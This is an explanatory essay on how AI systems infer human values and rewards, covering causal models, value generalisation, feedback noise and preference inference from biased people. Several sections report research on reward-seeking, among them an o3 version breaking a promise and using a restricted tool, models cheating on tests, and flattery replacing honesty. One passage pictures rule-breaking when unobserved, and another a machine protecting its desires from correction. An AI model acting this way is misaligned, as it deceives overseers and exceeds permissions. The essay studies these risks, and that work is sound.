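The tea robot's owner has never shown it what she thinks about pruning, so it has to infer what she wants done with the roses from what it learned indoors. Supporters of the causal approach expect the robot to do this better if it knows what causes her reactions than if it knows only what correlates with them.

### Why causes should transfer

Changes in circumstances often leave the underlying mechanisms alone. If a woman stops inviting guests, the rule that connects guests to polite smiles stays as it was and simply applies less often. Let c stand for the causes of a reward r. The probability of observing both is

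P(c, r) = P(c) × P(r | c).

P(c) describes how often each combination of causes occurs, and P(r | c) describes the mechanism that turns causes into reward. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. If the shift affects only P(c), a learner that has learned the mechanism correctly can keep using it.

In the robot's old log, the owner smiled on 74% of the evenings with tea, because the robot mostly made tea when she had guests. If the guests stop coming, a model fitted only to tea and smiles still predicts a smile on 74% of evenings with tea. A model that also includes the guests correctly predicts 20%, her rate on evenings without them.

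The argument is sound, but it depends on several conditions all holding. The learner must have found the real causes, the mechanism must stay the same, and the learner must have seen enough of it. The simulated robot that pushed its spoon behind a person's head was using a real cause, the spoon's position, but had hardly any recordings from that region. The learner must also recognise the same causes in the new situation, and a system trained on its conclusions must end up pursuing them.

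### Do the causes of reward stay the same?

Puberty changes the strength of people's drives, so the mechanism is not quite constant even within one life, and it varies more between societies. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, point out that people in some places find spicy food painful, while people elsewhere find food without spice bland. Some parents encourage curiosity while others discourage it, and some people put their families first while others try to be impartial. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that differences in physical environment explain all this variation, and attribute much of it to social learning. Technology also creates situations that no earlier person could have reacted to.

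Some of these changes disappear when the learner includes more causes. The rats' change of taste, for example, disappeared once the graph included the body's need for salt. Similarly, enjoyment of chilli may depend on both the chilli and what a person grew up eating, and the rule relating them may be much the same everywhere.

However, a more stable rule usually requires more information about the person. "People come to like what those they admire like" might hold in nearly every culture, but a robot in a particular woman's kitchen couldn't use that rule without knowing whom she admired when she was young. The learner would also need data from people with many different upbringings, since it can't learn the effect of an upbringing from people who all had the same one.

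### Values that nobody has shown

Even if the mechanism is constant, a machine's version of a person's values can be right about all the values she is able to communicate and wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalisation problem*. It matters more as machines become more capable. A program that only chooses the next song needs to know her taste in music, but a machine that could affect a whole society would need to know her views on unprecedented events.

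Statistical methods can partly predict what a person will value in a new situation. Spotify, for example, predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of other listeners. De Font-Reaulx thinks this approach will fail for highly personal situations, where other people's tastes are a poor guide, and for new kinds of events, where there is nothing to generalise from.

He proposes instead that values have a *generative rational structure*, in which a person's basic values and beliefs together generate the rest of their values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin shares his objection to a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin almost certainly values health. An ordinary utility function cannot support this inference. It can represent how much someone values vaccination and how much she values being free of flu, but not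 that she wants the vaccination because she wants to be free of flu.

To store such links, he suggests a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with probabilities attached. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and the sum covers the outcomes xᵢ that o affects. With ¬ for "not", the impact on one of them is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)].

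The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In this simple form, the list of outcomes must not count the same benefit twice.

Suppose the robot has learned that a visit from an old friend is worth 10 to its owner, a good summer of roses is worth 5, and going without either is worth 0. The roses have grown over the garden path, and the friend walks with a stick. Cutting the roses back would raise the chance of a visit from 50% to 90%, but lower the chance of a good summer of roses from 90% to 60%. The impact on the visit is (10 × 0.9) − (10 × 0.5) = 4, and the impact on the roses is (5 × 0.6) − (5 × 0.9) = −1.5. If the owner has no feelings about pruning itself, its value to her is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The robot can conclude that she would want the roses cut back, although she has never expressed a view on it.

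The probabilities have to describe what would follow if somebody brought o about. A thermometer by the bed is a sign of flu, so ordinary conditional probabilities would make thermometers seem very bad, even though putting one there doesn't make anyone ill. De Font-Reaulx therefore treats o as an intervention in the person's model of the world.

The example also shows weaknesses in the method. If the owner doesn't know that the roses keep her friend away, then by her own beliefs pruning is worth −1.5, and the robot should not prune them. De Font-Reaulx discusses a similar case, in which a smoker wrongly thinks that smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should follow the wishes people have or the ones they would have if they knew more. The robot may also lack facts about the owner. Her late husband may have planted the roses, which could make r(o) strongly negative, and the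 robot could not infer this from what it knows about friends and flowers. Errors in the estimated values can also change the advice. If the visit were worth 3.5 instead of 10, the total would be −0.1, and the robot should not prune.

The sum also puts everything on one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think is sometimes impossible. De Font-Reaulx considers the neuroscientific evidence for expected-value calculations overwhelming, but Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually makes them. De Font-Reaulx's method should work best for outcomes that would damage almost everything a person cares about. He makes a good case that the normal human attitude to catastrophes is easy to infer, but most everyday decisions involve conflicts between a person's values.

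### A caregiver who leaves

Children learn many of their values from praise and scolding, and keep them when no parent is watching. An ordinary reinforcement learner would not keep them, because it unlearns any behaviour that stops bringing reward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner reproduced this in a simulation. A figure in a five-by-five grid had to get around three obstacles to reach a green square. It lost 0.045 points for each move forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it arrived. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each. After that, the figure still lost points for moving forward but earned none for arriving, and its performance quickly fell to zero.

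A second learner used the caregiver's rewards to train a neural network that predicted them, an *internal social reward* model. Its total reward was

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i,

where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s the caregiver's reward and R_i the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. This learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

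In a harder test, the caregiver was present only while the grids had one obstacle. The learner then practised for another 6,000 episodes on grids with five obstacles, guided by its internal reward. Over ten runs, it scored significantly higher than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05). Its score did not differ significantly from that of a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards (p = 0.32), though ten runs are too few to show that the two were equal.

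Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the internal reward might carry over better than the behaviour because a reward model only has to judge one step at a time, while a policy has to produce a whole route. This is a good argument for learning what people approve of instead of copying what earned their approval. But the test introduced new obstacles while keeping the caregiver's goal, the same green square, so the learner did not have to predict what the caregiver would think of a different goal.

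Incomplete training caused problems even in this simple world. When the network learned from only a twelfth of the data, the figure's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but the figure reached the square less and less often. It had found a loop of moves that the flawed network rewarded.

### Which situations count as alike

To judge a new goal, a learner needs some idea of which known cases it resembles. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether machines apply learned values to new situations more reliably when they group actions the way people do.

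Suppose a machine knows that people give stealing candy a moral score of 10 out of 100 and returning a lost wallet a score of 90, and it has to judge reading a friend's diary. If it weights the theft at 0.8 and the wallet at 0.2, based on how similar each seems to the new case, it predicts a score of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 90) = 26. A machine with a stranger sense of similarity might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, predict 66, and read the diary. The learners in the experiment used a more refined calculation that also accounted for how similar the known actions were to one another.

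Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, and people rated how moral each action was and how similar each pair was. They also obtained similarity scores from 16 programs that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of the language model GPT. A simple learner used each set of similarity scores as its fixed measure of how alike the actions were. In the first phase, the learner chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds and received people's morality rating for each choice, with a little noise added. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning any further.

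The more closely a learner's similarity scores matched people's, the more moral its choices were in both phases. As Wynn and colleagues had predicted mathematically, mistakes about how new actions resembled known ones reduced performance more than mistakes about how the known ones resembled each other. They repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity scores significantly improved choices among the new actions for every kind except difficulty. They suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

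Programs with human-like similarity scores may be better in other ways too, so comparing them does not prove that similarity made the difference. Wynn and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate simulation of more than 2,300 runs, in which they corrupted a learner's similarity scores by varying amounts. The learner's choices got worse as the corruption increased, and with badly corrupted scores it chose worse than with no scores at all. The main limitation is that the human raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the learners had to match average ratings. The exception for difficulty suggests that the benefit may shrink when a machine has to learn what is specific to one person.

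### Concepts without a counterpart

People's values are about the world as they picture it. The owner of the tea robot wants her friend to feel welcome, but the robot may represent the visit as positions, sounds and temperatures, with no variable for "welcome". Wentworth, who treats reward as evidence about values, named this the *pointers problem* in 2020. A machine needs some way to connect the things in a person's picture of the world to the right things in its own.

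A more accurate picture of the world can make learned values harder to apply. A patient in the year 1600 might have asked a physician to balance her humours, the four bodily fluids that doctors then believed in. A modern doctor has no humours to balance, but can infer that she wanted the balance for her health. This kind of inference doesn't work for a basic value, which serves no further goal. Kurt, the man who tries to maximise holiness, has no underlying goal to pursue instead if the best description of the world does not include holiness.

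One reason for optimism is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum post, finds this plausible for concepts like "tree" but less so for love and laughter, which may be hard to grasp without the brain circuits behind them. A very intelligent machine might also think in concepts that people lack, just as "voltage" would have meant nothing to anyone 500 years ago. Its values could then be a patchwork that matched human approval only during training. This is less likely for language models, because they learn from human writing. The post accepts that they may understand human concepts well, but they could still reason mostly in other concepts.

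In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to situations where its usual signs no longer occur together. An agent could attempt this by keeping both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" as possible goals, and asking or acting cautiously in any level where the two differ. As with the tests of tea and company, this works only if the right goal is among those the agent is considering.

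### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes counts concept extrapolation among the main dangers of fixing a machine's desires too early. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers an AGI with one learning process that builds a model of the world and another that keeps adjusting the AGI's desires to predict its reward function more accurately.

Too much adjustment leads the machine to exploit every mistake in the reward function. If human approval counts as reward, for example, the machine might kidnap people's families to make them approve. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a milder case, in which a chatbot learns from human ratings. The chatbot could learn to be honest, by avoiding statements that contradict its own beliefs, or it could learn to avoid statements that contradict the user's beliefs. The two rules are about equally simple, but the second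 predicts the ratings better, because users are sometimes wrong about which statements are true and rate them accordingly. With enough training, the second rule would therefore replace honesty.

Suppose a system initially estimates the value of secretly breaking a rule at −1. It occasionally does so anyway and receives a reward of 0.5 each time because nobody notices. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate after n violations is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which becomes positive after the eleventh.

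Developers could stop adjusting the desires before this happens. They might even find the machine's concept of human flourishing, turn it into a strong desire by hand, and protect it from change. But the result would depend on what the machine had learned by then, and the machine would have to extend its old concepts to new situations without correction. Byrnes considers it too crude to stop all adjustment at a set time. The machine might also protect its own desires, much as he avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. This would help if its desires were good, but it would make bad ones hard to correct.

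Human compassion suggests a more selective approach. Byrnes imagines a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens whom nobody on Earth will ever meet, and get his spouse a bubble tea in return. He would not press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. On his account, the brain updates its model of other people only when innate detectors register that somebody is present, but it keeps using the model when nobody is there. People therefore don't unlearn compassion from the many occasions when hurting someone out of sight has no consequences for them.

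Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner has a similar design, since it trains its internal reward only on the caregiver's actual reactions and keeps using that reward afterwards. But when it had too little data, it settled on a model of the caregiver too early and then exploited that model's mistakes, so a single system can have both problems. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

### What current training produces

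Developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a central research question is how well tests predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One obstacle is *reward-seeking*, in which a model does what it believes its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards. During training, such a model can behave exactly like one that wants what its developers want.

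Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by intervening on the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders preferred a compact way of writing loops in computer code and users preferred the ordinary way. The other set reversed these preferences. If f is the compact style, G the grader and D the other party, then

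grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where rate_f is how often the model uses the compact style. The contrast is necessary because a model that had only read that graders like a style might use it for other reasons, such as assuming that users like it too.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents put users, developers and a fictional European regulation in conflict with one another, the gaps changed comparatively little.

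A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
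|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises in the early version, probably because reading so much about honesty brought it to mind. This affects both copies, so it does not explain why the gap was so much larger late in training. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. The gap on the loop question was 33 points in an open-weight model before Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained it to cheat on tests, and 86 points afterwards.

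This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it does not show how common reward-seeking is in released models, which also receive safety training. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. These rates are low, but a reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would also behave well. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being supervised heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. However, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some predictive value.

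### When more varied training backfires

A perfectly causal reward function would not guarantee that the trained system cares only about the causes of reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines traits that spread during training although nobody rewards them. It uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

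Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and those answers happen to be more accurate. The reward depends only on accuracy, and averages 0.6 for flattering answers and 0.4 for the others. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. In a small simulated version of reinforcement learning, traits that correlated with the cause of reward spread in this way, and the equation tracked them closely. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

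The usual remedy for such correlations is more varied data, which provides the overlap that the robot's log lacked. If the coin is on the left in some levels, running to the right no longer earns the reward there. But every new training environment also has a grader, and doing whatever the grader rewards succeeds in all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore conclude that more varied training will not be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

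More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

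Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates, and each one multiplies the strength of a successful strategy by 1.01. A local skill gains only from updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking gains from all of them but starts out 1,000 times weaker. With two environments, each local skill gets 500 updates and ends up about seven times stronger than reward-seeking. With ten environments, each local skill gets only 100, and reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times stronger. The same arithmetic applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including a sincere wish to do what the developers intend. Which of those two ends up stronger depends on how often the grader's mistakes favor reward-seeking and on which was more common to begin with.

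Redwood Research likewise expects training to favour a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets it selected. Its post *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would do very well by this standard, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also help good motivations get selected. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so a model that takes it is still following instructions.

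Varied data is still the right way to correct a robot that confuses tea with company. It can't train away reward-seeking when the grader assigns the reward, because developers would need cases in which the grader approves of one thing and the reward goes to another. Developers can still look for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues recommend doing so throughout training instead of waiting until the model is in use.

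## Noise, bias and inconsistency in feedback

A grader's quality depends on the judgements it learns from, and people's judgements are often inconsistent. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, mislabelling about 3% of the comparisons was enough to ruin the performance of simulated robots. But answers can also conflict for reasons other than accidental errors, and the usual remedy, collecting more answers, works only for accidental errors.

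### Four reasons for a split vote

The tea robot's engineers ask 1,000 owners whether an evening with tea and talk is better than one with tea alone. Of the answers, 700 favour the talk and 300 do not. Perhaps everyone prefers the talk, but 30% pressed the wrong button. Perhaps the talk was always the first option on the screen, and many people pick whatever comes first. Perhaps 70% of owners like talking to robots and the rest don't. Or perhaps few of them had a view until they read the question, which described the talk as "company" on 700 forms and as "interruption" on 300. The totals are the same in each case, but further answers have different effects:

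| Cause of the split | Effect of more answers of the same kind | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The errors cancel out | Asking the same person the same question again |
| Systematic bias | The wrong conclusion looks more certain | Changing the suspected cause, such as the order of the options |
| Disagreement between people | The size of each group becomes clearer, but not whose wishes should count | Recording who gave each answer |
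| Preferences formed while answering | The effect of the wording becomes clearer | Rewording the question, or asking again months later |

If each answer is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right. Random error can also help show how strong a preference is. An owner who never made mistakes would reveal only which of two evenings she prefers. But if she picks the better one 73 times in 100, we can use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much better she finds it. A rate of 95 in 100 would imply a larger difference.

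Survey researchers have studied the problem in the last row of the table for decades. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when he asked them the same political questions at different times, because they had no opinion but answered anyway. In other experiments, people chose differently depending on whether they read of a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback depends on both people's preferences and the interface used to collect the feedback.

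Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two public collections of ratings of chatbots and prompts. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors should mostly cancel out, so a shift this large suggests that the inconsistent raters also erred in a particular direction. These changes do not show that the remaining ratings were right, because removing any group of raters will reverse some close votes, and inconsistent raters may also have different values from the others.

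A consistency check also misses biases that never vary and differences in how raters interpret the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will repeat their own answers next month, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they were answering different questions.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

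To correct for a bias, a learner has to know which part of a person's behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can establish this, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

In this model, a reward function R represents what a person wants, and a *planner* p, which includes all her biases, turns those wants into behaviour. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

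Their argument first assumes that the observer knows the policy π perfectly. Lack of data is then not a problem, since further observation would add nothing. Amin and colleagues' remedy of choosing new tasks would not help either, because the policy already covers every task.

The next step is that every reward function fits. Given any R at all, one can define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. An owner who always takes tea could therefore have any of these explanations:

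| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea | She takes the best option |
| Anti-rational | To avoid tea | She takes the worst option |
| No reward | Nothing | She takes tea regardless |

Scientists often use *Occam's razor*, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely, to choose between theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. If the explanation is successful, adding one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function makes this program produce the policy. No successful explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

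Short instructions can also turn a person's policy, π, into each of three trivial explanations. In the first, she gets a point for whatever she does in each situation and picks the action with the most points. In the second, she loses a point for whatever she does and picks the action with the fewest points. In the third, her reward is always zero and her planner produces π. If the shortest program for π has a million bits and converting between π and an explanation takes 100 bits in either direction, every successful explanation needs at least 999,900 bits, and the trivial ones need at most 1,000,100. The trivial explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

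Reversal is also a problem for sensible explanations. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. So for any sensible account of a person's values, there is an account with exactly the opposite values that is about as simple.

The last premise is that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of what they want. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to state the size of this effect for each person, and separately for chocolate and wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes change after a single conversation, so the policy alone does not determine them.

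This premise is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with examples. It matters because, on the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation were even 50 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be far more probable. The argument from reversal does not need the premise and is enough to show that simplicity cannot reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposites. The possible harm is also large because, without further assumptions, whatever an agent does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

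### What could settle the matter

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A mild one is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-rational owner, but not the explanation that gives her a point for whatever she does, since that explanation makes her perfectly rational. To rule it out, we need another assumption, for example that people's rewards depend on outcomes and not on the actions themselves.

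Few would object to either assumption. The learner that had to find out whether a hum meant approval succeeded with the help of a similar one from its designers, that random actions usually fail. Choosing assumptions is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A devout man who fasts until he is faint may be acting on his deepest values or harming himself because of a false belief, and different observers will build different assumptions into the machine.

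Known psychological biases supply more detail, but they also rest on normative assumptions. Psychologists call the effect of social security numbers on how people value wine a bias because they assume the numbers are irrelevant to what the wine is worth. That assumption is surely right, but it is a judgment about value rather than an observation. The list of known biases is also incomplete.

We can learn more from evidence about mechanism, because the impossibility result applies only to inference from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his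 confidence, that he will. Her action fits both explanations, but if we could see how her brain made the decision, we would know whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or bad.

This works only if we know what the parts of the program refer to, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. This is the symbol grounding problem again, which neuroscientists have partly solved for hunger but not for shame or friendship. Even for hunger, we have to assume that a signal that makes an animal repeat an action counts as good for the animal. Knowing the mechanism therefore lets us make fewer assumptions, but we still need some.

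### Building mistakes into the model

In practice, engineers make assumptions and see how well they work. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

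Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18. A hungry woman is three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. The doughnut seems worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the meal 18/6 = 3, so she sets off for the café. If her route passes the shop, then at its door the doughnut seems worth 10 and the meal, still two steps away, only 18/3 = 6, so she buys the doughnut. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop, while a *naive* one does not.

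The program used Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error by how well they explained a person's movements. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as noise. The full model assigned a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

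That figure is weak support, because an even split is within its margin of error of 7 points. The model also assumes that the person's real preference is the one without discounting. Many people would accept this normative assumption for doughnuts, but the observed trips could not establish it.

Assuming the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work. A machine that attributed her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

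They therefore trained a neural network to learn how a person plans, biases included. The people were simulated and moved around small grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. In one version, the network first saw 7,000 tasks in which the experimenters told it what the person wanted, and then had to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would obtain by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

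| Simulated person | Network that assumes perfect planning | Network that assumes random slips | Network that learned how the person plans | Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Makes random slips | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Makes random slips and is naive about temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
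| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from a neural network's imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning about people's biases. Their results support this only for people who make no random mistakes. The exact calculation did better for all six kinds of people in that group, but the network that had learned how people plan did better for five of the six kinds who made random mistakes, often by a wide margin.

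The successful network relied on thousands of tasks in which the designers already knew what someone wanted, and designers seldom have that information. Another version worked without it, but only if the network began by imitating a perfect planner. Without that starting point, it obtained almost none of the possible reward, as one would expect from the argument about reversal.

A bias can make a person's behaviour more informative to a learner that understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

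### People who are still learning

A person new to a task changes her behavior as she learns, and an observer that treats her as fixed may mistake her early attempts for preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated this on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. Even after 181 demonstrations, an observer that wrongly assumed the simulated person had finished learning gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected by chance. An observer that knew the person was learning, but was somewhat wrong about how, often gave it 20% or more.

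Changes in a person's choices can reveal her preferences. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her presses don't show which fruit she prefers. But someone who is still learning what the buttons do will press the same button again after getting an apple if she prefers apples, and switch if she prefers bananas.

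Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can recover in general about a person's reward function. They first assumed only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by predicting that her latest action is the best one. They proved that no method can be sure of recovering the rest of her reward function, however long the observer watches. For example, a man who tries every kind of film and settles on thrillers leaves little evidence about how he would rank comedies and documentaries.

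A more specific assumption about the man's errors lets an observer infer the full ranking. If his opinions settle and he keeps choosing at random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, he might end up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. An observer who knows how random his choices are can calculate the differences in reward from these proportions. This extra knowledge comes entirely from the assumption about his errors, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

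### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model produces only a small error in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that for any model, any set of observations and any margin, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but whose reward function the learner will get badly wrong. However, this person has to differ from the model at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe, which would be a strange coincidence.

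The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming *log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person less likely to choose it. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, and c measures how sharply her behaviour depends on her rewards. Halving the model's inaccuracy halves the bound. In experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people playing a video game, small inaccuracies in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

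Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject some of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. Hong and colleagues require a single best-fitting reward function, although there are usually many, and they compare reward functions by the distance between the rewards they assign. Two reward functions that assign only rewards close to zero are close together by that measure, even if one is the exact opposite of the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that depends on how the two functions rank courses of action. They found that an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

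Some rewards cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a learner assumes a discount rate of γ = 0.98 and infers that its user gains 980 on entering the garden and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. When she enters, the discounted loss is 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, so a visit has a net value of zero and her behaviour cannot provide evidence against the inference. If the true rate is 0.99, however, the discounted loss is 990 and each visit has a net value of −10. A machine that used the inferred rewards with the correct rate would keep her out of the garden for no reason, and larger cancelling amounts would make the mistake worse.

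A small error about how the world responds to the person's actions can be equally harmful. An error about how random her choices are is harmless in this respect, because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor.

These are worst cases. A learner that avoided needlessly large rewards would not wrongly infer the gain and loss in the garden. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in a way like this, as long as the true one remains among them. Neither paper establishes how large the errors are for ordinary people in ordinary tasks, but estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error in the assumed rate is almost certain.

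### Detecting bias by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) asks whether an observer could at least detect that a person is biased. It considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options, such as cafés, and learns from good and bad visits. A person with a fixed bias might remember every good visit correctly but half of the bad ones as good. A café that is good 60% of the time then seems good on 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of visits, and one that is good 40% of the time seems good on 70%. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town where the true figures are 80% and 70%, so an observer who sees only her choices can only guess whether she is biased.

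*Confirmation bias*, by contrast, grows with confidence. The surer she is that a café is good, the more readily she overlooks a bad meal there. In the model, she may keep choosing the worse café forever. An observer can expose this bias by arranging a run of bad meals at the café she trusts, since an unbiased person would eventually switch cafés and she would not.

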